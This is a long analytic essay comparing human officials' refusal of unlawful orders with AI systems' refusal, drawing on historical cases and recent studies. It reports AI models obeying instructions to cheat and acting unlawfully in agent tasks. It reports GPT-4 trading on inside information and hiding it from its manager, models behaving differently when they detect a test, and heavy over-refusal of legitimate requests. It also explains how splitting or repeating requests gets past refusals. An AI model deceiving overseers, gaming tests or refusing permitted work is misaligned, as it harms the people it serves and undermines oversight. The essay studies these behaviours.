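4. She must still refuse if the act would violate human dignity, or if it is a criminal or regulatory offence and she can recognise it as one.

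When delay would be dangerous and there is no time to reach the higher superior, the official must act immediately, subject to the same exceptions, and can ask for written confirmation afterwards. Nearly identical rules bind state and local officials, and the Landesschulamt Sachsen-Anhalt's *Rechtsvorschriften zur Verbeamtung gem. Erklärung 2* (2024) sets them out for new teachers.

A German official who thinks an agency is misreading a benefits law must therefore apply that reading once two superiors have insisted on it. An American official in the same position could refuse outright, and the law would protect her if she was right. The German procedure requires less courage from officials and produces less resistance. But it also makes a named superior accept responsibility, possibly in writing, which may lead some superiors to drop the order.

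The procedure also depends on confidentiality. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, explains in *Informations- und Fragerecht eines Abgeordneten bezüglich Remonstrationen von Beamten* (2021) that an objection goes into the file on the matter concerned, not the official's personnel file. Usually only the official's superiors know of it. The paper warns that publishing objectors' names could harm their careers and discourage others from objecting.

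### When is refusal worth the cost?

A simple model shows how conscience and job security combine. An official refuses an order when

*M* + *q* × *F* > *K* × (1 − *s*)

Here *M* is the moral burden on her of obeying. *F* is the penalty she would suffer if a court later held her liable, and *q* is the chance that a court would. *K* is the damage refusal would do to her career if nothing protected her, and *s* is the share of that damage that tenure and the law prevent.

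In this invented example, losing the job would cost each official 40 months' pay. Obeying carries a 5 per cent chance of a penalty worth 40 months' pay, so the expected liability is 2 months' pay. Tenure cuts the career cost by three-quarters, to 10 months' pay.

| Moral cost of obeying | With liability added | Without tenure (refusal costs 40) | With tenure (refusal costs 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
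| 4 | 6 | Obeys | Obeys |
| 15 | 17 | Obeys | Refuses |
| 25 | 27 | Obeys | Refuses |
| 50 | 52 | Refuses | Refuses |

Tenure changes the behaviour of the two officials in the middle. The one at the top obeys even when her job is safe, and the one at the bottom refuses even when she could easily lose hers. A government that wanted more refusals could protect jobs better or recruit people who care more about the law, but neither would have much effect without some of the other.

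Doubt about whether an order is unlawful can lead an official to obey it. Suppose the official whose moral cost is 15 thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that the order is unlawful. Her reasons for refusing fall from 17 to 10.2, because she may be objecting to something harmless. The expected cost of refusing rises from 10 to 22 (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 40), because the agency can dismiss her for insubordination if she is wrong. The cost of refusing now outweighs her reasons for it, so she obeys. A leader can therefore win obedience without threatening anyone, by finding a lawyer to write that the order is legal.

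The same official would probably object under the German procedure. If the burden of raising a doubt with two superiors is 3, her 10.2 exceeds it. She will still carry out the order if they confirm it.

### Nixon's appointees

President Richard Nixon's attempts to misuse the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) tested officials who had no tenure. On a White House recording from May 1971, Nixon said he wanted an IRS commissioner who would do as he was told and go after enemies but not friends. He appointed Johnnie Walters, a tax lawyer. In September 1972 the White House counsel, John Dean, gave Walters a list of several hundred people connected with George McGovern's campaign against Nixon and asked the IRS to investigate them.

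Walters told Dean that this would be disastrous. He took the list to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in a safe. The following year he gave it to the congressional committee that oversees taxation, whose staff found no sign that the service had acted on it. Nixon could have dismissed Walters or Shultz at any time.

Career employees in the same agency had a worse record. In 1969, under pressure from Congress and the White House, the service set up a small unit later called the Special Service Staff. The unit chose targets for their political activity rather than evidence of tax offences, and it built up files on more than 11,000 people and organisations. A new commissioner closed it after four years. Its staff could have claimed civil service protection, but they were doing routine clerical work on files their superiors had approved,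 and few of them would have felt much moral discomfort on any given day.

The best-known refusals in American government came a year after Dean's request. Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate burglary and its cover-up, had demanded recordings of Nixon's conversations. On 20 October 1973, Nixon ordered the attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Cox. Richardson had promised the Senate that he would remove Cox only for extraordinary impropriety, so he refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his post. The solicitor general, Robert Bork, who was next in line, carried out the order. In November a federal judge ruled that the dismissal had been illegal because a regulation protecting Cox was still in force.

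These men fit the bottom row of the table. Richardson had given his word in public, so he had much to lose by obeying. Refusing also threatened his career less than it seems, because a former cabinet member with a reputation for integrity can find other work. Such men had some career independence without tenure, unlike a benefits clerk with a mortgage and skills that only one agency needs.

The refusals turned an order that might have passed as routine into a national scandal, but they did not save Cox's job, because Nixon needed only one person to agree. Within two weeks the administration had appointed another special prosecutor, who later obtained the recordings.

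### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the strongest evidence that job security alone is not enough to make officials refuse unlawful orders. From 2015 the Department of Human Services used annual income figures from the tax office to look for overpaid welfare recipients. It often averaged a person's yearly income over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

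Averaging produces false debts whenever income is uneven. A student might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and correctly claim benefits for the second half. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The department then asked people like her to disprove the debt with old payslips.

The Royal Commission into the scheme reported in July 2023. It found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, had advised in late 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. In early papers for the minister, officials accepted that legislation would have to change, but the proposal that went to the cabinet no longer mentioned this. The Commission concluded that Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent because she knew her minister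 wanted it.

Further warnings followed. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that debts based on averaging had no legal basis. The department neither appealed nor changed its practice, and the government did not reappoint him when his term ended. In 2018 an outside law firm gave Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and Social Services never asked for a final version. The government stopped averaging only in November 2019, after its solicitor-general had advised against it. By then it had wrongly recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 people.

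These officials had different levels of job security. An Australian government can end the appointment of a department's head, so Campbell had little more protection than a political appointee. The lawyers and managers below her were mostly permanent employees, whom an agency could dismiss only on grounds listed in statute. Some spoke up. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors that the department was taking money people did not owe, but they continued the practice.

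Doubt about whether the programme was lawful helps to explain why so few people refused. Each person handled one part of a programme that others had apparently cleared, and nobody was ordered to steal. An official who worried about the programme's legality could assume that a lawyer had already settled the question. When officials leave advice in draft, the doubt remains, and it gives people a reason to obey. In the model, their *M* was low and divided among hundreds of people, and *q* was close to zero. Tenure reduces what officials lose by refusing, but it could not give these officials a strong enough reason to refuse.

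### The Adams prosecution

In February 2025 Emil Bove, the acting U.S. deputy attorney general, ordered federal prosecutors in Manhattan to drop a corruption case against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. One of his reasons was that the case limited the mayor's ability to help enforce immigration law. Bove wrote that the decision did not rest on the strength of the evidence.

Danielle Sassoon, a career prosecutor who was temporarily leading the office, refused. In a letter to the attorney general, Pam Bondi, she wrote that Adams's lawyers had in effect offered help with immigration in return for a dismissal, and that she could not ask a judge to approve such an exchange. Bove denied any bargain and accused her of insubordination. Sassoon resigned. The department moved the case to its Public Integrity Section in Washington, where more prosecutors resigned. In all, at least seven people left.

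Edward Sullivan, a veteran of the section, then signed the motion to dismiss, reportedly to spare his colleagues. In April Judge Dale Ho dismissed the charges permanently, so that the administration could not revive them to pressure Adams. Ho noted that a court cannot force the government to prosecute, but wrote that the government's reasons smacked of a bargain.

Sassoon's temporary post gave her no security, but several of those who left after her were career prosecutors with legal protection against dismissal. That protection might have saved their jobs after months of litigation, but it could not have stopped Bove from giving the motion to someone else. Their refusals still had an effect. Sassoon's letter gave the judge and the public an account of the negotiations from inside the department, and Ho's ruling barred the administration from reopening the case.

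### How common is refusal?

No one publishes a count of refusals. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform said in 2017 that employees had not often invoked the 1989 protection, and the Congressional Budget Office expected that extending it to rules and regulations would add few cases. The office thought a 20 per cent rise in whistleblower cases was unlikely, and estimated that processing the extra cases would cost less than $500,000 a year.

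The small number of legal claims could mean that officials seldom receive unlawful orders, that they usually obey them, or that superiors often back down when someone objects. The Board's records include only cases in which an official refused, suffered for it and sued.

Famous cases are also a poor sample. When an attorney general refuses, newspapers report it, but compliance by hundreds of middle managers comes to light only through an inquiry, like the one Australia held after losing in court. Comparing cases of refusal and compliance can show what influences refusal, but not how often it happens.

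Researchers have tried to get round this by asking officials how they would react to a bad leader. In *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage* (2022), Christian Schuster and colleagues studied public servants' readiness to leave, to object or to undermine a leader who does not serve the public. Gary Hollibaugh and colleagues have studied why public employees rebel. Such experiments are useful for comparing situations, because researchers can change one detail of an order at a time, but they are a poor guide to the true rate of refusal. A respondent risks nothing by ticking "I would refuse", so in the model's terms the survey measures *M* and sets *K* to zero. On the invented numbers, all four officials in the table would tell a researcher that they would refuse, but without tenure only one would actually refuse.

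A government could produce better figures. The German Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste) concludes that asking how many officials have formally objected raises no privacy problem, as long as the answer identifies nobody. If each ministry published a yearly count of objections and of the orders that superiors then withdrew, it would be clear whether the German procedure changes decisions or only records doubts.

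### The case for obedience

Many thinkers have held that officials should refuse very little. In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), the German sociologist Max Weber wrote that an official may protest against an order he thinks wrong, but if his superior insists, the official's honour lies in carrying it out "exactly as if the order agreed with his own conviction". Weber thought the apparatus of the state would collapse without this discipline. A politician's honour, by contrast, lies in taking personal responsibility for his decisions, which he cannot pass on. The third step of the German procedure is close to Weber's rule for officials.

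In the early 1940s, the political scientists Carl Friedrich and Herman Finer disagreed about what makes an official responsible. Friedrich thought that modern government had become too technical for elected politicians to control in detail, so a responsible official had to answer to professional standards and public feeling as well as to superiors. Fellow experts could judge whether he had done so. Finer replied that a person is responsible only to someone who can correct and punish him. Officials who follow their own idea of the public good may be wrong, and citizens cannot vote them out. Finer expected officials' private sense of duty to decay wherever elected bodies stopped enforcing it.

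Finer's argument is persuasive against an official who blocks a lawful policy because she dislikes it, but much weaker against one who refuses an unlawful order. Laws come from an elected legislature, so an official who refuses to break one is obeying elected authority, and the superior who gave the order is evading it.

The modern American version of the case relies on examples. For the America First Policy Institute's *Tales From the Swamp*, James Sherk, who had worked on domestic policy in Trump's first White House, interviewed former political appointees about career staff who resisted them. Appointees described these incidents:

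- Political appointees asked a civil rights section of the Justice Department for eight lawyers to work on a discrimination case against Yale University, and the section's career staff said that none of them would do it.
- A unit of about a dozen people at the Labor Department planned to take so long over a draft regulation that, by one appointee's calculation, each would write one line a day.
- Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services crossed out new members' start dates on advisory committee paperwork and wrote in the day before Trump took office, which put the appointments ahead of his hiring freeze.
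- Environmental Protection Agency lawyers failed to tell appointees about important cases, so the appointees searched public court records to find out what their own agency was arguing.

Sherk argues that voters lose out when staff frustrate a president, because they can remove the president but not the staff. He also cites research that agencies with liberal staff make fewer policy changes under conservative leaders and take longer to make them. In the 2020 fiscal year, agencies removed only a quarter of one per cent of tenured employees. He wants Congress to let agencies dismiss any federal employee at will.

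Sherk's evidence gives the appointees' side but not the employees', and an appointee may mistake a legal problem or a heavy workload for hostility. Sherk also writes that faithful staff were a majority, or close to it, in most agencies. But some of the incidents would be hard to excuse on any account, including a falsified date, which no theory of lawful refusal covers.

The government gave similar reasons for its 2026 rule. The Office of Personnel Management's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026) says that supervisors find it very difficult to remove employees. The rule is also meant to let agencies quickly dismiss people who obstruct democracy by "intentionally subverting Presidential directives", a phrase quoted in National Law Review's *New Federal Rule Removes Civil Service Protections for High-Ranking Career Employees* (2026). Scott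 Kupor, the agency's director, accepts that most civil servants carry out the law faithfully but says that others "resist or slow-walk" a president's policies because they expect no consequences.

Max Stier, head of the non-profit Partnership for Public Service, responds in FedScoop's *Roughly 50,000 could lose federal workforce protections under new OPM rule* that the change would let a president replace experts with unquestioning supporters. Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026) reports that about 94 per cent of public comments opposed the proposal, though commenters are seldom typical of the public.

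### Unlawful or merely unwelcome?

Both sides in this dispute can accept that officials should refuse to commit crimes and should not sabotage policies they dislike. They disagree about orders that fall between these cases, because officials often have to act before anyone knows whether an order is lawful.

In January 2017 Sally Yates, the acting attorney general, told the Justice Department not to defend Trump's first ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries. Trump dismissed her the same day. An essay in National Review argues that an official who cannot in good conscience carry out a president's policy should resign rather than defy him. Courts soon blocked the ban, and the administration replaced it. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld a later version by five votes to four.

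One of Sherk's examples is harder to classify than he suggests. Appointees told a career lawyer at the Justice Department to write a memo justifying new guidance on state voting rules. He took the assignment but wrote that the law did not support the guidance. Sherk lists this as unacceptable work and points out that the Supreme Court later rejected the lawyer's reading of the law. But the lawyer did what Weber asked of an official. He objected openly to the people entitled to overrule him, and they did so by giving the work to someone else.

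Openness is probably the best practical test. If an official refuses openly and gives a legal reason, her superior can answer her, replace her or take the question to a court. Nobody has that chance when she resists by losing a file or spending a year on a two-week draft, and no one can check whether her reason was the law or her politics. The test is imperfect, since the Yale lawyers refused openly and, according to Sherk, had no legal reason.

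Tenure affects open and hidden resistance differently. Suppose in the model that an agency can prove deliberate delay only one time in 20 under tenure, so an official who delays has an expected loss of 2 (a twentieth of 40). Without tenure, the agency can act on suspicion alone and does so one time in four, which raises the expected loss to 10. An official who mildly dislikes a lawful policy, and would accept a loss of 5 to avoid carrying it out, delays under tenure and obeys without it. This is the result Kupor and Sherk want.

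The official in the third row of the table has reasons worth 27 to refuse an order she believes unlawful. She also hates deceiving people, which adds 12 to the burden of delay. Under tenure, open refusal carries a burden of 10 and delay a burden of 14, so she refuses openly. Without tenure, the burdens are 40 for open refusal and 22 for delay, so she pretends to comply and delays. On these numbers, making officials easier to dismiss would reduce petty obstruction, but it would also lead officials to conceal some of the most serious legal objections.

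## Do AI systems refuse unlawful or abusive orders?

*AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) argues that AI systems working for the US government would by default lack the reasons human officials have to resist an order, whether openly or by quiet delay. The law protects employees who refuse to break it, a later president's prosecutors may charge those who obeyed, and officials bring political, moral and social commitments to work. Unless a law required otherwise, the paper argues, AI systems would probably be built to obey their superiors and ultimately the president.

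Their claim is about what happens if nobody intervenes. They do not oppose AI in government, and some would give it a large role.

The formula for an official's refusal helps to make the claim precise. An official refuses when *M* + *q* × *F* > *K* × (1 − *s*), meaning that the moral burden of obeying and the risk of a penalty outweigh the unprotected damage to her career. A court cannot fine or imprison an AI system, and the system has no career, so *F* and *K* are both zero. That leaves *M*, which in an AI system is whatever tendency to refuse the order its training has produced. Training also produces a tendency to carry out instructions, which we can call *H*. The system refuses when

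*M* > *H*

O'Keefe and colleagues in effect predict that *H* will exceed *M* in government systems unless someone insists on the opposite. They list officials' reasons to resist orders but not their reasons to obey. The main reason to obey is fear of losing their jobs, which an AI system also lacks.

### Why rulers need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader reason why obedient AI would matter. It argues that states and economies serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because the institutions need people's work. The influence people get from being needed is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Even the worst regimes of the past depended on people, which gave those people some influence and set some limit on what the regimes could do. A state that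 lived on taxes from AI companies' profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group needs many others to cooperate if it is to seize power illegally, and that it would need fewer of them if AI could do their work.

President Nixon needed his tax commissioner's cooperation to have George McGovern's supporters audited, but the commissioner locked the list of their names in a safe. If an AI system had chosen and conducted the audits, the White House would have needed only the system and the few people who ran it to comply.

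These arguments would be much weaker if AI systems refused abusive orders as often as people do. Researchers have begun to measure how often AI systems refuse, but mostly in settings outside government.

### Instructions to cheat

The most direct comparison of people and machines is in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), which used a standard test of honesty. A participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives one cent for each point reported, so they can earn more by lying.

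In one version, 390 people wrote instructions for somebody else to do the reporting. The instructions went to language models and to another 975 people, who acted as agents and earned a bonus for following them. Both people and machines almost always complied with instructions to be honest. When told to cheat as much as possible, 42 per cent of the human agents complied, compared with 93 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

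In a second experiment, closer to ordinary life, participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35 per cent of the declared amount in tax, which went to the Red Cross. Human agents followed 26 per cent of the instructions to declare nothing, and GPT-4 followed 61 per cent.

When Köbis and colleagues gave each kind of agent the instructions meant for the other, the machines still complied more, so the gap was not due to people writing differently to machines. They repeated the die-roll test with three other models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent.

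Köbis and colleagues then tried adding a warning. Their wordings ranged from a reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity to a statement that the model was not permitted to misreport die rolls under any circumstances. They put the warning either in the system prompt, which holds an operator's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's request. The strongest wording worked best at the end of the request, where it cut the odds of compliance by about 99 per cent in the die-roll test and 94 per cent in the tax test. Most of the other warnings reduced cheating without ending it.

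These results are a problem for a government that wants its AI to refuse unlawful orders. A ban worked best when it named the exact misconduct, but no agency can list every unlawful order in advance. It also worked best when it was written into the request itself, which in an agency would come from the person giving the order.

The experiments have two weaknesses. The human agents risked only a small bonus, while an official may risk a career, so officials might comply more often. Developers have also replaced all four models since. But newer models will not necessarily do better, since GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded most readily to the warnings.

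Köbis and colleagues also found that people ask for more dishonesty when they can avoid spelling it out. About 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported their own die rolls. When they had to tell a machine which number to report for each roll, about 75 per cent were honest. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent were. An agency head could likewise give an AI system a savings target without ever telling it to reject a valid claim. Human staff face such targets too, but a caseworker can ask her manager what the target means, and the manager then has to answer.

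### Requests for power

Cheating on a die roll harms hardly anyone, so models might be more careful when more is at stake. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested this by sending 768 requests to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. Each request was for help towards a goal, with no method specified. The first three examples in the table are invented.

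| Type of request | Example | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| The user gains power and nobody loses any | A clerk wants to qualify for a senior grade | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power and the user gains none | A clerk wants a manager to lose control of her budget | 14.5% |
| The user takes power from someone else | A clerk wants to take over the manager's budget | 23.6% |
| Nobody's power changes, but the subject is sensitive | A user wants to know how a type of scam works | 20.3% |

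All 24 models refused power grabs more often than the other two kinds of request about power. They refused them 6 percentage points more often than would be expected from adding together their reluctance to help the user gain power and their reluctance to make someone else lose it.

The models also refused power grabs more often when more people were affected, from 13.8 per cent of the time when the target was one person to 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society. Martorell and colleagues found no such rise for the sensitive requests that left power unchanged. The models therefore seem to respond to something about taking power, and not only to alarming words. This fits some developers' published rules that models should not help to concentrate power illegitimately.

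The test measures how readily models hesitate. A low refusal rate does not prove that a model would help a tyrant, because the requests avoided unlawful means and wanting to replace somebody is often legitimate. The test may slightly overstate hesitation, because the models answered with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In a preliminary check on eight models, switching it on reduced refusals on average.

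The differences between models matter more to a government. The most compliant model refused about 1 per cent of requests and the most cautious about 35 per cent. An agency that chose its system for price and speed could unknowingly get a model at either end of that range, and a leader who planned to abuse the system could deliberately choose the most compliant one.

Models were also more reluctant when the request came from a user who claimed to be an AI agent. In an agency where AI systems pass work to one another, they might therefore be more reluctant to carry out an abusive order. But Martorell and colleagues point out that this gives AI agents an incentive to pose as people.

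### Obvious crimes and unlawful paperwork

Models refuse most reliably when a request is openly criminal. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) sent 322 requests that broke the laws of war to eight models from late 2024 and early 2025. They based the requests on 161 rules compiled by the International Committee of the Red Cross. One was for ways to force medical or religious staff to fight on the front lines. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every request, and Mistral Large refused the fewest, at 89 per cent. The models refused less reliably when a request used technical language or was for computer code.

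Many refusals gave no reason. OpenAI's o3-mini refused 99 per cent of the requests but gave a reason in only 8 per cent of cases. A bare "I can't help with that" gives a superior or a court no legal reason to examine. Explanations are easier to improve than the refusals themselves. After Mavi and colleagues added a standing instruction describing the relevant law, every model explained more of its refusals, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 25 to 98 per cent.

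An official is more often given an ordinary task that she can carry out lawfully or unlawfully than an order to commit something like a war crime. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven AI agents on such ordinary tasks. The researchers gave them harmless-sounding requests in six areas of European Union law, including data protection, discrimination and consumer protection, and checked whether the settings the agents chose in their software tools were legal. In an invented example, an employee asks an agent to send customers a newsletter, and the mailing tool has a setting that includes people who never agreed to receive it.

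The best agent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted lawfully in 55 per cent of the runs that counted, and the worst, Qwen3 14B, in 38 per cent. Among the three Qwen models, the larger ones did no better than the smallest. Lichkovski and colleagues put the text of the relevant law into Gemini's standing instructions and told it to comply, but this made little difference.

These figures are rough because Lichkovski and colleagues left out runs in which an agent did not use the necessary tool, which removed about 70 per cent of runs in the worst category. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may know the law better. But these failures matter in an agency, because a model that refuses to help terrorise civilians might still average incomes for a scheme like Robodebt without objection.

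### Rules that do not deserve obedience

In most of the experiments described so far, a good subordinate would have refused more than the AI systems did. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) looked for the opposite mistake, refusing too much. The users in their test cases wanted help to break a rule that was unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or ought to have had an exception. One was a journalist under authoritarian censorship. The researchers kept only cases in which they thought a reasonable person would see the problem with the rule at once.

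Eighteen model versions from seven families, including Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.4, failed to help in 75.4 per cent of 19,430 responses. This figure includes replies that offered sympathy or suggested a complaint but did not help with the request. Some requests called for knowledge that someone else could use to do harm. Without those requests, the models still declined 59.6 per cent of the time.

More than half of the unhelpful replies discussed what was wrong with the rule and still declined. The grading program found such discussion more often than human reviewers did, so the true share is probably lower. The models distinguished somewhat between good and bad rules, helping users break bad rules 24.6 per cent of the time and good ones 4.2 per cent. Grok 4 helped users break bad rules most often, at 58 per cent, but it also helped them break a third of the good ones.

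A defender of these refusals could say that a public servant should act much the same way. Max Weber wanted officials to object and then obey, and a clerk who sends a citizen to an appeals office instead of helping her cheat is doing her job. That defence is reasonable in the case of the housing rule, but weaker in the case of the censored journalist, who may have no honest office to appeal to.

The study also suggests a problem that it did not test. In an agency, an unjust rule would come from the model's own superiors. A model that declines to help a citizen evade the rule, simply because it is a rule, might apply it to thousands of citizens for the same reason. Refusing to break rules protects against an official who wants to steal, but not against superiors who write unjust rules.

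### What the tests leave out

Most of these studies sent a model a single message and recorded its first answer. None put a model inside a government agency, with official instructions, access to files and superiors who say the lawyers have approved the plan. A legal opinion can persuade a doubtful official to obey, but none of the studies tested whether it would persuade a model.

An unlawful order may also arrive in pieces. Suppose an agency head wants to stop benefits for people who attended a protest. She could divide the work into four tasks:

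1. Match a list of names from the police with the agency's benefit records.
2. Find the matching files that lack a recent proof of address.
3. Write to those claimants and ask for proof within ten days.
4. Close the file of anyone who does not reply.

Suppose a model would refuse the whole order 95 per cent of the time, but would refuse each of its four tasks only 2 per cent of the time because each looks routine. If those refusals are independent, dividing the order raises the chance that the model carries it all out from 5 per cent to 92 per cent (0.98⁴).

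Dividing the work deceives people too, and it helped to keep Robodebt going. But officials work in the same building for years, and a clerk may hear at lunch where the list of names came from. A single AI system that handled all four tasks could in principle see the connection sooner than four clerks would, but only if the agency let it keep a record of earlier tasks and consider them together. An agency head with something to hide would have no reason to allow that.

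Repeating a request can also get past a model's refusal. A model that starts each conversation afresh does not remember, as an official would, that it has already refused an order. If it refuses nine times in ten and each attempt is independent, somebody who tries 20 times has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts would not be fully independent, since a model may refuse some requests every time. Even so, the refusal rate on the first attempt overstates how well a model would resist a persistent superior.

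Newer experiments test AI agents in conditions closer to real work. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes agents that buy for a company whose rules require certified suppliers. Under pressure to complete the task, agents got around the rule because following it would have cost the company money. The paper also describes a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader under pressure from its manager, traded on inside information and then hid the reason for the trade from the manager. No one had ordered it to break the law. An agency that rewarded its AI system for meeting targets could produce the same behaviour.

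Good test results may not carry over to real use either. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns of "performative compliance", where a model obeys the law during testing and breaks it once oversight weakens. She cites experiments in which models changed their behaviour when they detected a test. The risk is greatest for crude tests, such as a request to terrorise civilians that comes without any context, because a model could easily recognise them as tests.

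### A subordinate with nothing to lose

The case for AI starts from the fact that fear can make officials obey unlawful orders. In the invented example of four officials, only one refused an unlawful order when refusing meant dismissal. The threat of dismissal does not work on a model, because its *K* is zero. If its training has put *M* above *H* for a certain order, it will refuse that order however angry the minister becomes, in every office and from its first day at work.

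The threat of dismissal could reverse the result of the cheating experiments. The human agents who refused to cheat gave up only a small bonus. If refusing had meant losing their jobs, many more people might have cheated, while the models would presumably have cheated about as often as before. When a model reliably refuses an order, such as one to commit the most blatant war crimes, it may already be a safer subordinate than a soldier who fears a court martial. Only Köbis and colleagues gave the same orders to people and machines, so nobody yet knows how many orders this applies to.

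However, consistency is dangerous when the training has missed something. Suppose an unlawful order goes to 1,000 officials, each with an independent 40 per cent chance of refusing. About 400 will refuse. If one model does all their work instead, and outsiders judge that there is a 40 per cent chance that its training covers an order like this, either all of the work stops or none of it does.

Whether the officials or the model offers better protection depends on the order. If each official's obedience harms a separate group of claimants, the expected harm is the same either way. If the plan needs nearly everyone to cooperate, as a mass arrest might, 400 refusals would probably make it fail, whereas the model would carry it out 60 per cent of the time.

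A leader can also test an order on a copy of the model to find out beforehand whether it will obey, whereas asking 1,000 officials whether they would obey would reveal the plan.

### Conscience, deference or caution?

Three explanations could account for a model's refusals. It may respond to how wrong the act is, as a person with a conscience would. It may defer to rules whatever their merits. Or its training may have made it cautious about certain subjects, so that it declines any request that seems to involve them.

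The best evidence for something like conscience is that models refused power grabs more often when the group that would lose power was larger. They also helped people evade bad rules more often than good ones. But in the tax experiment, GPT-4 followed most instructions to cheat a charity, which it should not have done if it judged acts by how wrong they are.

Deference to rules explains much of what Pattison and colleagues found. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) reports similar deference. Claude Code agents abandoned a harmless check of a server's free disk space because a notice on the server denied access, even when they had been told in their instructions that the owner had approved the check. But deference cannot be the whole explanation, because other agents broke a purchasing rule to save money.

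Trained caution is the explanation for refusals that fits the widest range of results. In the PowerBench tests, models that often refused power grabs also tended to refuse sensitive requests unrelated to power, which suggests that each model has a general level of caution. Caution also explains refusals that have no sensible moral basis. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models rejected up to 98.2 per cent of legitimate questions in a test that US Army and special forces veterans developed.

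The refusal rate depends heavily on the questions. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), another military test, refusals were rare, at 1.7 per cent for Qwen 3 Next 80B, and tended to cluster around the gravest subjects, such as the treatment of detainees. The paper counts refusals as failures, so an armed force that chose its models by such a test would favour those that refuse least.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 70 per cent of models' refusals cited ethical reasons and 23 per cent gave no reason. Claude Opus 4.6 cited ethical reasons in 92 per cent of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92 per cent of its refusals. Training shapes a model's explanations as well as its decisions, so an ethical explanation may show only that the developer preferred refusals to be worded that way.

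The claim that AI systems obey by default is therefore too strong for flagrant crimes, which current commercial models usually refuse. It is much closer to the truth for the unlawful orders that civil servants are likely to receive, which tend to involve a figure on a form, a changed deadline or a list of names. To refuse these, a system must know the law and suspect that something is wrong; caution about violence and weapons is not enough. The agents that Lichkovski and colleagues tested often acted unlawfully even when nobody had asked them to.

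## Who would report wrongdoing if fewer people took part in government work?

Once an agency has carried out an unlawful order, it is too late to refuse it, but anyone who knows about it can still report it. Disclosure also takes fewer people than refusal. Two officials refused to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor, but Nixon needed only one who would do it. A single person can disclose wrongdoing, even without having received the order or having any power to stop it.

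### The Ukraine complaint

In a phone call on 25 July 2019, President Trump asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to look into Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election, and Biden's son. At the time, the administration was withholding about $391 million in security aid that Congress had approved for Ukraine.

About a dozen White House officials listened to the call. The intelligence official who later complained was not one of them, but pieced the story together from what more than half a dozen colleagues said in the course of ordinary work. Some of them said White House lawyers had told staff to move the record of the call to a computer system meant for highly classified material. The official had also learned that the White House budget office had suspended the aid.

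Intelligence officials cannot lawfully take classified information to a newspaper, but a 1998 law gives them a route to Congress:

1. On 12 August the official filed a complaint with Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, and addressed it to the intelligence committees of Congress.
2. Atkinson had 14 days to assess it. On 26 August he sent it to the acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, as a credible and urgent concern.
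3. The law gave Maguire seven days to forward it to the committees. Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern, and he held it back.
4. On 9 September Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, without revealing what it said.

The administration released the aid two days later. By the end of the month the public could read the complaint and the White House's record of the call, and the House of Representatives had opened an impeachment inquiry. The House impeached Trump in December. The Senate acquitted him in February 2020, and he dismissed Atkinson in April.

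In *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?*, Goodwin and Salem (2026) credit this disclosure with drawing sustained attention to the withheld aid. The disclosure nearly failed at the third step and succeeded because a second official, Atkinson, kept pursuing the matter. It also depended on office conversation. If software had prepared the record, frozen the aid and moved the file, fewer people would have had anything to mention to a colleague.

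### The arithmetic of keeping a secret

Suppose that *n* people know about some wrongdoing and that each of them reports it with probability *p*, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1 per cent over a four-year presidential term, at least one of 500 people will almost certainly report wrongdoing, but in a group of five almost certainly nobody will. The first column of results in the table shows this case.

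| People who know | Each reports with probability 1% | Average still 1%, but fear silences everyone half the time | Each reports with probability 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99.3% | 50.0% | 39.4% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 31.8% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.8% | 0.5% |

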